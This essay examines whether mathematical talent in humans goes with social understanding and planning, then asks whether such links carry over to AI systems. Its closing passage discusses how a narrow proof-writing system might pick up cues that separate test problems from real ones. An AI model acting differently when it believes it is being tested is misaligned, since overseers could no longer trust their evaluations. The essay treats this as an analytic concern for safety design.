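The patients with early brain injuries had no known talent for mathematics, so their cases don't show whether someone with poor social understanding can do original mathematical research. Simon Baron-Cohen, the Cambridge psychologist who developed the Eyes Test, has tested one person with poor social understanding who clearly can do such research.

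### A Fields medallist takes the Eyes Test

Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (1999), in *A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome*, studied three people with this form of autism: a professor of mathematics who had won the Fields Medal and two university students. All three did poorly on the Eyes Test. They could tell the person's sex from the same photographs of eyes, so difficulty seeing the pictures didn't explain their scores. They also did well on questions about how physical objects behave and on the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle.

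Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that theory of mind is independent of IQ, executive function and reasoning about the physical world. In an interview for *Think Different?* (Morton, 2001), Baron-Cohen said that the medallist had "no difficulties at all in abstract reasoning" but scored significantly below average on the photographs. He argued that a general problem with the mind could not produce this pattern, so the deficit must be specific.

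The three cases show that a person can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, but not that the abilities are statistically independent, which would mean a correlation of zero. The pooled correlation between IQ and the Eyes Test, based on 77 results, is 0.24, and three cases are too few to refute it. The researchers also chose people with a diagnosis that requires social difficulties. That is a sensible way to find out whether a combination of abilities exists, but it cannot show how common the combination is among mathematicians.

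The study's only social test was the Eyes Test, and psychologists dispute what it measures. In *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, the earlier group study that introduced the test, adults with autism or Asperger syndrome did badly on it but recognised basic emotions from whole faces as well as other people did. So someone who fails the Eyes Test may still notice that a colleague is angry. A test that uses photographs also can't measure how well a person teaches, bargains or wins an argument.

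The planning test is weak for a different reason: a mathematician or a computer science student might already know the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, players move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They can solve it for any number of discs by moving all but the largest to the spare peg, moving the largest to its destination, and then moving the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. With *n* discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The method is a standard example in mathematics and programming courses. A good score is weak evidence that someone could run a laboratory, or make everyday decisions such as choosing a restaurant, which the brain-injured accountant E.V.R. did slowly.

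Baron-Cohen (2002), in *Is Asperger Syndrome Necessarily Viewed as a Disability?*, later cited these cases as evidence that some adults with the syndrome have reached the highest levels in physics and mathematics despite their difficulty with empathy. This is true of the mathematician, but the physicist, though very gifted, was still a student.

*Studies of Theory of Mind* reports a similar pattern in a larger study of children. Those with Asperger syndrome did worse than other children on intuitive psychology and better on intuitive physics. But knowing how levers and pulleys work is very different from doing research mathematics, and the medallist is still the only research mathematician tested. His result alone refutes the claim that exceptional mathematics requires an average score on the Eyes Test. It is still unknown whether exceptional mathematics requires an average ability to persuade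 people, because nobody tested that.

### Autistic traits in students and olympiad winners

If many mathematicians resembled the medallist, the difference should show up in larger groups. *The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2001) introduced a questionnaire with 50 statements, such as "I find social situations easy". People score a point for each answer more typical of autism. The researchers posted it to several groups, including 16 winners of the UK Mathematics Olympiad and thousands of Cambridge students, of whom 840 replied.

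Men score slightly higher than women, and 15 of the 16 olympiad winners were male, so the fairest comparisons are with men. The mathematics students below include both sexes.

| Group | People | Total (of 50) | Social skill | Communication | Imagination | Attention to detail | Switching attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men from the general population | 76 | 17.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
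| Male humanities students | 119 | 17.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Mathematics students | 85 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Olympiad winners | 16 | 24.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Autistic men | 45 | 35.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

A higher number always means more autistic traits, so a high figure for social skill means less of it.

High general ability does not seem to raise the score. Cambridge students as a whole averaged 17.6, not significantly different from the general population's 16.4, and biology and medicine students averaged only about 15. The higher scores have more to do with mathematics, or with the people who choose it, than with general ability.

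Critics have objected that the questionnaire favours people who like numbers. According to the encyclopaedia article *Simon Baron Cohen*, Baron-Cohen replied that no questions are about mathematical interest and that many studies have linked the questionnaire to scientific and mathematical talent. His first claim is hard to accept, since item 19 is "I am fascinated by numbers" and other items are about number plates, dates and telephone numbers.

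Even so, those items don't explain much of the difference. They all belong to the scale for attention to detail, which contributed only 1.4 of the 6.7 points by which Olympiad winners outscored ordinary men. Social skill contributed 2.3 and imagination 2.2.

A better objection is that those two scales partly measure taste. Of the ten items on social skill, five are about what people enjoy or prefer, such as whether they would rather go to a library than a party. Only two are about whether they can work out what others are thinking or intending. On the imagination scale, people score points for not much enjoying fiction or for liking to collect facts about types of car or bird. A teenager who spends his weekends on olympiad problems would probably prefer the library, but he may still understand other people well.

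The communication scale comes closer to testing skill. It covers whether people can read between the lines, whether they notice that a listener is bored and whether they are often the last to get a joke. The olympiad winners scored almost the same as ordinary men, at 3.0 and 2.8. With only 16 winners, that similarity could be due to chance, and the mathematics students scored one point higher than ordinary men, though only half a point higher than men who studied humanities. All of these scores are self-reports, which are poorly suited to measuring whether people notice what others think of them.

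### What the averages leave out

Most mathematicians in these groups scored well below the autistic range. Baron-Cohen and colleagues suggested 32 as a useful cut-off, which 79 percent of the autistic adults and about 2 percent of the general population reached. If the mathematics students' scores followed a bell curve, about 6 percent of them reached it and more than a quarter scored below the average man. A randomly chosen mathematics student would score higher than a randomly chosen male humanities student only about two times in three.

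Some reports misstate the finding. One later article on autism in mathematicians cites the survey as confirming that a much higher proportion of "Asperger people" study mathematics, physics and engineering than the humanities. But the survey counted autistic traits and did not diagnose anyone, and its engineers averaged 17.9, the same as ordinary men.

The researchers invited the highest-scoring students to an interview, and 11 came, all of them in science or mathematics. Seven met the criteria for autism or Asperger syndrome. Baron-Cohen, who interviewed them, made no formal diagnoses, partly because no parent was there to describe their childhoods and partly because none of the seven complained of being unhappy. Many said that nobody at university found it odd to avoid company and pursue a narrow interest, and that people even valued it. All 11 described earlier problems at school, such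 as isolation, bullying or difficulty making friends. Baron-Cohen did not know each student's exact score, but this did little to guard against his seeing what he expected, because he interviewed only people who had scored 32 or higher.

The sample may also be biased, because four students in five did not answer the questionnaire. The response rate was similar across subjects, which lessens this concern, but mathematicians who recognised themselves in the questions may have been more willing to answer than those who didn't.

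Baron-Cohen told Morton about a related result, that about 12 percent of the fathers of autistic children were engineers, compared with about 5 percent of men in general. He cautioned that the other 88 percent were not engineers. Even a real difference between groups can be almost useless for judging an individual engineer.

### Diagnosing the dead

Some writers have tried to enlarge the sample by including historical figures. In *Autism in Mathematicians* (2003), the mathematician Ioan James writes that there seems little doubt that Newton, Cavendish, Einstein and Dirac had Asperger syndrome. He reports other people's arguments about Ramanujan and John Nash, and thinks Banach and Riemann might be worth considering. He concedes that such diagnoses are "inevitably somewhat speculative", because the records lack the information a clinician would ask for. He says the diagnosis of Einstein is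 widely accepted, but adds that none of the many detailed biographies mentions it.

In 2001 Baron-Cohen told Morton that it was irresponsible to diagnose people at a distance. But two years later, *Were Einstein and Newton afflicted by an obscure form of autism?* (Arthur, 2003) reported Baron-Cohen's view that both men could have had Asperger syndrome.

Baron-Cohen could not diagnose a student he met in person, partly because he had no parent's account of the student's childhood. Letters and anecdotes about Newton, who died in 1727, are therefore not enough to diagnose him. Biographers also tend to record odd behavior and leave out ordinary behavior.

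The criteria add to the problem because one sign of the syndrome on James's list is an all-absorbing narrow interest, and it is difficult to imagine a great mathematician without one. Anyone who looks for this sign among famous mathematicians will find it, but they would also find it in many composers, generals and chess players. James himself finds it easier to name mathematicians with manic depression than with the syndrome, among them Abel, Sylvester and Cantor. To learn anything about mathematics in particular, someone would have to look just as hard for the signs in the lives of equally famous people in other fields.

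Even if the diagnosis of Newton were correct, it wouldn't show how well he could deal with other people. He may have been friendless and difficult, but he spent his last three decades running the Royal Mint, where he pursued counterfeiters through informers and interrogations and sent several to the gallows. He was also president of the Royal Society for more than twenty years and used the post against Leibniz in their quarrel over who had invented calculus.

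### Creative and average mathematicians

In 1970, Ravenna Helson and Richard Crutchfield, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, published a comparison between men whom other mathematicians considered especially creative and men with an ordinary doctorate in the subject. They used intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and the men's descriptions of how they worked. The creative men were not noticeably more intelligent than the others. The groups differed mostly in personality and in how they approached research.

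Helson's 1971 study made the same comparison among women. Again, the creative mathematicians differed little, if at all, from the others in intelligence. The creative women were more introverted, flexible, rebelliously independent and absorbed in their research, and less willing to let other people influence them.

These studies don't show that intelligence is irrelevant to mathematics. Everyone in them had a doctorate, which restricts the range of intelligence scores and so weakens their correlation with creativity. If intelligence and mathematical creativity correlated 0.5 in the population, and these mathematicians' intelligence scores had half the population's standard deviation, the correlation among them would be about 0.28. Studies with a few dozen people in each group could easily miss a correlation of that size.

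The findings on social ease need similar care, because both studies compared mathematicians with other mathematicians. They may be evidence that the best mathematicians are more solitary than the rest, but not that mathematicians in general are more solitary than lawyers. Introversion is a preference for less company, not a failure to understand people, and an introvert may be very persuasive in a letter or a seminar. Resisting outside influence makes a person hard to persuade, but it is little evidence of whether she can persuade others.

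Working conditions could also explain the women's independence. American universities of that period often denied women permanent posts, and many had rules against employing the wives of their own professors. A woman who kept producing original mathematics under those conditions probably had to be independent, whatever her temperament at the start.

William Gustin interviewed about 20 outstanding young research mathematicians in the United States, along with many of their parents, for *Developing Talent in Young People*, a 1985 project led by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom that covered fields from swimming to sculpture. Few of the mathematicians had been prodigies. Many remembered working alone on long projects as children, such as building models, and teaching themselves things before they were taught them at school. Their parents tended to value learning and to take their children's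 questions seriously.

This fits the independence described in Helson's work, but Gustin did not test intelligence or theory of mind. Successful adults may also remember their childhoods in a way that suits what they became. Many children who build models alone go into other careers, and without interviews with them, it is impossible to say whether solitude helped Gustin's subjects become mathematicians or is just common among bookish children.

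### Mathematicians in government, finance and politics

The mathematicians in these studies did not have to persuade anyone or carry out a plan involving other people. A few eminent mathematicians have done so in public.

John von Neumann proved one of the founding theorems of game theory in 1928 and did important work in pure mathematics, quantum theory and computing. He was also one of the most influential scientific advisers in Washington. In the 1950s he chaired the committee whose report led the US Air Force to speed up its work on long-range nuclear missiles, and he then joined the Atomic Energy Commission. Colleagues remembered him as a genial host who knew many jokes. His judgement is more open to question, because he reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which the government was right not to carry out.

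Jim Simons won a major prize for geometry, and a theory that physicists still use is named after him and Shiing-Shen Chern. He had earlier worked as a codebreaker for a defence institute, which fired him after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War. He then built a strong mathematics department at Stony Brook University, mostly by persuading good mathematicians to join. His investment firm, Renaissance Technologies, ran a fund that averaged about 66 percent a year before fees over three decades, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The fund chose its trades using statistical models rather than judgments about what other traders were thinking, so its returns are evidence of mathematical skill. His hiring is better evidence of skill with people, because he recruited academics who knew nothing about finance and got them to share their work with one another.

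Cédric Villani won the Fields Medal in 2010 and a seat in the French parliament in 2017. When his party chose another candidate for mayor of Paris, he ran against that candidate, was out of the party within months and received about 8 percent of the vote. In 2022 he lost his parliamentary seat by 19 votes. His record is weaker evidence about his political ability than it appears. Dozens of political novices won seats with President Macron's new party in 2017, and the party label might have been enough to elect a mathematician with no political ability.

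Nicușor Dan is a stronger example of a mathematician with practical ability. He won gold medals with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1987 and 1988, earned a doctorate in mathematics in Paris and returned to Romania, where he became known for challenging illegal building projects in court. He lost two elections for mayor of Bucharest before winning the next two. In May 2025 he was elected president with about 54 percent of the vote, after finishing some 20 points behind his opponent in the first round. Luck and dislike of the other candidate surely helped, but he also had to persuade a great many people and persist for years.

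### Gödel, Perelman and Borcherds

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 showed that some true statements are unprovable in any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic and has axioms that a procedure can list. Practical life was much harder for him. Before his American citizenship hearing in 1947, he decided that he had found a flaw in the Constitution that would allow a dictatorship. Albert Einstein and the economist Oskar Morgenstern went with him, hoping to keep him off the subject, but he started explaining it to the judge, who steered him away. Later he became convinced that people were trying to poison him, and he relied on his wife to prepare his food. When she was in hospital for a long time, he more or less stopped eating. He died in 1978, weighing about 30 kilograms.

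Gödel was seriously ill, and severe illness is poor evidence about how abilities are normally related. But his ability to prove theorems evidently survived his breakdowns and stays in sanatoria in the mid-1930s. A few years later, he proved that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets.

Grigori Perelman won olympiad gold with a perfect score as a teenager, and Dan did the same a few years later. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, then gave up his job and turned down the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. He has avoided journalists ever since. In 2003, though, he toured American universities and patiently answered questions about the proof. When he refused the money, he said that he disagreed with the decisions of the organised mathematical community and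 that Richard Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. He may have understood other mathematicians quite well and disliked what he saw, although people often cite him as a genius who could not cope with the world.

Richard Borcherds has described his difficulties more openly than most mathematicians. Singh (1998) interviewed him for *Moonshine and the mathematician* two weeks after he received the Fields Medal. Borcherds did not like to collaborate, no longer taught, and would rather read a paper than talk to its author. He had once read a list of six signs of Asperger syndrome and thought he had five, though this is a first-hand report and not a diagnosis.

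In the early 1980s Borcherds invented vertex algebras, now an important area of research. For several years hardly anyone took an interest, and he admitted that this was partly his own fault. Poor communication delayed his recognition but did not stop him from having the idea. At the time he worried about keeping his job and thought of dropping out. He then spent eight years on the moonshine conjecture, which links an enormous group of symmetries to an apparently unrelated part of number theory. He found the key step in 1989, on a bus stuck behind a landslide in Kashmir.

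Mathematics is unusual because people can succeed at it without being able to win others over, unlike in politics. A badly explained proof is still correct, and it can be recognized as correct if someone eventually checks it.

### How the choice of cases settles the answer

Von Neumann, Simons and Dan combined mathematical genius with worldly skill, while Gödel and Perelman had the genius without the skill. These cases are weak evidence of how the abilities are related, because examples of both kinds would exist under almost any correlation between them.

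In the earlier calculation for a country of 60 million, which assumed a correlation of 0.29, about 700 of the roughly 6,000 mathematicians at the 1-in-10,000 level would be below average at understanding people, and about 1,000 would be more than two standard deviations above average. Biographers could therefore find hundreds of examples of either kind.

Fame further narrows which mathematicians we hear about. We know about Dan because he won, but nobody writes a biography of a mathematician who lost a town council election and went back to teaching. Similarly, people retell the story of Gödel and the judge because it is funny, but they don't tell stories about logicians who handle paperwork competently. We therefore hear about mathematicians with unusual social gifts through politics and strange ones through mathematical folklore, but rarely about the large group in between, who are reasonably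 good with people and occasionally run a committee.

Selection matters much less for the narrower question of whether exceptional mathematics requires some other ability. One sound case of an exceptional mathematician who lacks that ability is enough to show that it isn't required, however the case was found. But most of the famous cases are not sound. Nobody measured Gödel's or Perelman's ability to read other people, and Perelman may have had no deficit. The 1999 medallist took a test, so his single score is better evidence than many anecdotes.

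To find out how common the pattern is, researchers would have to choose people before knowing anything about their personalities. They could take every olympiad gold medallist from certain years, or draw names at random from a register of mathematics doctorates, and choose a comparison group in the same way from a subject that is equally hard to enter, such as history or chemistry. Everyone would take several tests of how well they understand people. They would also bargain, try to change a stranger's mind, and organise something with too many parts to keep in their heads. Scorers should not know which participants are mathematicians.

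A study of 200 mathematicians at the 1-in-10,000 level would be large enough. If the correlation is 0.29, about 26 of them, give or take nine, should be below the population average at understanding people. If the true share were a quarter, there would be about 50, and the difference would be obvious. Recruiting them would be the harder part. Only a fifth of the Cambridge students returned a short questionnaire, and if the mathematicians who find other people most difficult were also the most likely to refuse, the results would make mathematicians look more sociable than they are.

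## Whether the human pattern carries over to AI

Even a perfect survey of mathematicians would only be a survey of people. To learn anything about machines from it, we have to assume that whatever ties abilities together in people would also tie them together in an AI system. The argument has four steps:

1. People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at planning, understanding others and other mental tasks.
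2. This is because difficult mathematics requires those abilities, or requires something that also produces them.
3. What difficult mathematics requires of a person, it also requires of a machine.
4. So an AI system that can write difficult proofs will also be able to plan, persuade and understand its own situation.

### Testing the argument

Step 1 is much better supported for some abilities than for others. Mathematical ability is only weakly correlated with scores on tests of understanding people, and nobody has a useful figure for its correlation with situational awareness. Even if the other steps were sound, the argument would give little reason to expect a system that is good at proofs to be persuasive.

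Step 2 assumes that the correlations come from what mathematics requires, but abilities can also be correlated because they share a cause. Lead poisoning, for example, lowers children's mathematics scores and damages their self-control, so the two will be correlated in a town with old lead pipes even if neither depends on the other. A good school that teaches both mathematics and debating has a similar effect. An AI can't get lead poisoning and need not have anything like a childhood, so correlations with these causes may not carry over to it. The genetic overlap between mathematics and reading doesn't show which explanation is right, because a gene could affect both through general brain health or by building some process that both subjects require.

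A process would carry over from people to machines only if the tasks themselves require it. A person or computer writing a 50-step proof has to keep track of what has been proved and what remains. Planning a wedding also requires keeping track of what remains. People use the same limited working memory for both, so someone with poor working memory will tend to struggle with both.

The weak point of step 3 is that a machine may meet the same requirement in another way. Proof assistants, the programs people use to write formal proofs, already display a list of everything still to be proved. An AI system that works from this list does not have to remember it, but the list would not help the system plan a wedding.

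Chess shows how badly inferences from human talent to AI can fail. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player, is much weaker than programs that are now fairly easy to write. Those programs can only play chess, but anyone who reasoned from grandmasters to machines would have expected them to hold a conversation too. Formal proof resembles chess in having fixed rules and a mechanical test of success. It is harder to search, because a chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, while someone writing a proof can introduce any definition or intermediate result at any step.

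Narrow systems have nevertheless proved some difficult theorems. In 1996 EQP, a program that could only manipulate equations, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems after training only on computer-generated geometry. These systems refute step 4 as a general rule. But each worked in a small area with few concepts, so they don't show that a narrow system could prove theorems across all of mathematics.

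### What every mathematician has in common

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he considers relevant to AI, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the scale continues far to the right. If he is right, research on mathematical talent mostly concerns small differences between people whose minds are largely alike.

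Even the most unworldly mathematicians have a great deal of ordinary competence. Kurt Gödel misjudged his citizenship hearing, but he knew what it was for and could explain a legal argument to a stranger in a foreign language.

Correlations cannot detect how much mathematics depends on abilities like these, because nearly everyone has them. This is range restriction at its most extreme.

One interpretation is that human cases understate how narrow a machine could be. Evolution gave people language, social understanding and the ability to get through a day because these helped their ancestors survive. Mathematicians inherit these abilities whether or not they use them in their work, so even the narrowest mathematician has broad abilities. An engineer can build a machine without any of them, such as a pocket calculator, which multiplies better than most savants but has no social understanding.

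The opposite interpretation is that this common base makes mathematics possible. Mathematicians may find proofs by reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes. They may picture an abstract space as if they were walking through it, treat a theorem as a place to reach, or guess what a colleague meant by an incomplete argument. In that case, a machine without the common base might calculate very well but never discover anything deep.

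We can't determine which view is right from the history of mathematics, because every mathematician has the common base whether or not mathematics requires it. Better evidence comes from people who lack part of the base. Rosemary Varley's patients could still calculate after losing their grammar, and the savant Michael, who had no speech, could factorise numbers. These cases favour the view that machines could do mathematics without broad abilities, but only for arithmetic. EQP and AlphaGeometry extend the evidence to proofs in restricted areas. There is not yet a clear example of a person or machine without broad abilities succeeding at mathematics that requires new concepts.

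### A general factor in language models

AI systems also provide some evidence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. Their developers grade them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Researchers can treat each model like a person taking a battery of tests and look for a general factor in the scores.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 AI models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than fluid reasoning.

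Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation. Contest mathematics had a loading of 0.87 on this factor, practical computer work through typed commands 0.83, and conversations in which the model has to help a user 0.82.

If the factor is the only link between these benchmarks, contest mathematics should correlate at 0.73 with the computer work and 0.71 with the conversations. These correlations are two to three times the 0.24 to 0.37 estimated for mathematics and practical judgement in people. So language models that are better at mathematics are usually also better at practical tasks, and this pattern is more reliable than it is in people.

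Much of the correlation between AI models' benchmark scores probably arises because newer and larger models are better at everything. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15 together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both increase with age. Krakauer found that release date alone explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in each of five benchmarks. Across 19 models, the first principal component, which is similar to the general factor, explained 90 percent of the variation, and 77 percent once he removed the trend over time.

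Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for the number of parameters. In his preferred analysis, the dominant factor split into two large ones, and he argues from this that it was largely a stand-in for size. However, the same split appeared when he rescaled the scores and left size out, so the rescaling seems to be responsible.

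Some of the correlation therefore remains after these corrections, but it does not have to come from a single ability. A company that hires better engineers and buys better training data will make its model better at nearly everything, much as a good school does with its pupils.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer analysed models from different periods on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and programming:

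| Release period | Models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised, with contest mathematics and advanced science starting to separate from other skills.

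Four models are far too few to show this, because with so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60 percent on average by chance. The 64 percent could therefore mean that the general factor had almost disappeared, or be noise. Krakauer himself says he cannot confirm a second factor. The 92 percent is more reliable because, with eight models, unrelated benchmarks would exceed 61 percent only about one time in 20.

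A comparison of the first two periods is somewhat better evidence of a decline. It has seven models in each period and includes a fifth benchmark, in advanced science. The share fell from 92 to 77 percent. But some of the benchmarks were becoming too easy for the best models. Correlations tend to fall when scores bunch near the maximum, as they do among gifted pupils who get every question on a test right.

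None of these batteries includes a test of persuasion or situational awareness. Even if they did, a general factor would not show that good mathematicians among the models were good at persuasion. It describes differences between models, so it cannot reveal a weakness that they all share. Take three invented models:

| | Proofs (out of 100) | Persuasion (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
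| Model B | 80 | 12 |
| Model C | 90 | 14 |

The correlation between proofs and persuasion is a perfect 1, yet the best mathematician of the three is hopeless at persuading anyone.

### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to have mismatches of this sort. Because AI systems have a different structure and history from people, they expect them to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they see no objective way to combine the countless goals and environments into one score.

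Their example is the IQ test. In people, skill at its puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but that would be a fact about humans, and a language model that does well on the puzzles may lack the other abilities. They also warn against treating a silly error as proof of low general ability, since humans fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, we should not assume that a system is persuasive because it can prove theorems, or harmless because it sometimes misreads a simple remark.

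The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). One of her examples is a school problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are slightly small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. Those models are now old, and current ones may not make this mistake, but few people who could solve olympiad problems would ever have made it.

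Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This is compatible with the general factor, which ranks models by their average scores over many questions, because Mitchell's claim is about individual problems. A model may solve one problem and fail another that a person would consider almost identical. It could therefore have the highest average on every benchmark and still get the problem about the small kiwis wrong.

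Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with humans more directly. They gave 10 models and 11 people two tests, searching boxes for hidden tokens and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Each test had easier and harder versions, and people mostly did worse on the same versions, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people's results. The results of two of the strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern about as closely, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative.

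The kinds of mistakes differed too. People said they went wrong mainly because they forgot which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of their moves, but several did very badly when they had to read the boxes from a picture.

These results support the idea that AI abilities are strange, but they also suggest the strangeness may fade as models improve. With so few people and models, this is only a hint. The models are also no longer the best available.

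### Whether research mathematics requires planning

The best reason to expect a link between mathematics and planning in machines is how mathematicians describe their work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research institute, about a problem he heard in a talk in 2016. He made no progress at first, but he kept the problem in mind and solved it in 2024. His solution used a result that other mathematicians proved only in 2023.

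Litt thinks the main obstacle to automating mathematical research is the same as for other work: models have not been able to do tasks that take a person six months. If he is right, a system that can do research mathematics must be able to choose promising questions, abandon dead ends and return to old problems when something new turns up. Such a system could presumably run other long projects too.

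Litt gave the interview before the mathematical results of 2026, and he underestimated how soon AI would produce them. His description of how people do research is still useful, but a machine may not have to work the same way. A computer can try in an afternoon what would take a person months, so it may need only a long search to solve a problem that would require a mathematician to organise years of work. Litt also had to hear about the 2023 result and see that it was relevant, whereas a system with a library of known theorems could look for useful ones automatically.

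An AI system that formally proves a statement supplied by someone else also skips much of what Litt describes. It still has to choose intermediate results and decide when to give up on an approach, so it needs some planning within the proof. Litt's account is therefore good evidence that a system doing independent research would need to plan, but weaker evidence that a system that only proves what it is given would need to.

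### Why general models produced the leading results

The leading mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, which can also hold conversations and write software. This mostly reflects how companies build AI, so it is weak evidence that advanced mathematics needs a general mind. A company can sell one general model to programmers, lawyers and students, while few customers would pay for a system that only proves theorems. ARIA dropped its plan for a specialised team because it expected general models to catch up.

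Nobody has given a narrow mathematical system as much money and computing power as a general one and compared the two. The success of general systems at mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematical ability requires general ability.

The success of general models suggests that they are currently the easier route to mathematical ability. Mathematicians explain most of their ideas in ordinary language, so a model that can read it has far more to learn from than one limited to formal proofs. It may learn strategies, analogies and warnings about dead ends that a formal proof leaves out.

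Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that concentrates on one task should improve more than one that spreads its resources over many. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't show whether learning physics or programming would help a system with geometry. Real subjects often share useful ideas. Specialisation might still work better with enough investment, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

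### Planning, persuasion and situational awareness

The three capabilities need separate answers, because the reasons they go with mathematics in people are different.

| Capability | Human evidence | Likely reason for the link | Does the reason apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reasoning and planning overlap, but some brain-injured patients with high IQs cannot organise errands | Both require choosing steps towards a goal | Yes within a proof, much less in everyday life |
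| Persuasion | Mathematics is only weakly linked to understanding people, and a Fields medallist did poorly on the Eyes Test | General ability, language and education | Not to a system trained only on proofs, but largely to one trained on human writing |
| Situational awareness | Almost none, because nearly all healthy adults have it | People need it to live, whether or not they do mathematics | No, though training or instructions can supply it |

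**Planning** is the hardest of the three to separate from proof. Suppose a delivery company describes its vans, roads and parcels mathematically and asks a system to prove that some sequence of trips delivers everything by noon. If the system proves this by constructing the sequence, the proof contains a plan. A system good enough at such proofs can therefore plan in any situation described to it mathematically. This matters for the safety proposals because they give the proof-writing system a mathematical model of the world.

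The system's plans would still be only as good as the description. Planning in everyday life also means noticing what matters and deciding which goals to pursue. The accountant E.V.R. could not do this despite his high IQ. A narrow system for writing proofs would probably have some ability to plan, but it might not be able to manage an open-ended project in the real world.

**Persuasion** should be much easier to leave out. A checking program accepts a formal proof if every step is valid, so the system that writes it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A system trained only on formal proofs would not have the words to argue about anything else. General models, however, learn from human writing, which is full of arguments, advertisements and apologies. They can learn to persuade from the same text they learn mathematics from, even though neither skill requires the other.

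In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the interviewer and writer Dwarkesh Patel argues against equating technical ability with influence. He remarks that physicists are not running the world, and argues that political leaders are powerful mainly because many people trust them or accept their authority. He thinks training AI on tasks such as programming makes it better at them without making it correspondingly more powerful.

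One reader objected that an AI system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and that thousands of copies could work together. That is a good reason to worry about general models, but it doesn't rule out building a system that has only one of these abilities.

**Situational awareness** does not seem necessary for any part of formal proof. A system can prove that there are infinitely many primes without knowing that it is a computer program, who is running it, or whether the task is a test. General models can learn such things from text about AI, training that teaches them to identify themselves, and the instructions they receive when someone uses them.

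A narrow system could still pick up clues from its tasks. If a file of theorems uses names such as "reactor" and "cooling pump", or if test problems are always shorter than real ones, the system might learn to treat some problems differently. This would be a very limited form of situational awareness. Designers could make it less likely by replacing the names with neutral symbols and using real problems as tests, but they could not assume it was absent, because the system might respond to a pattern they had not noticed.
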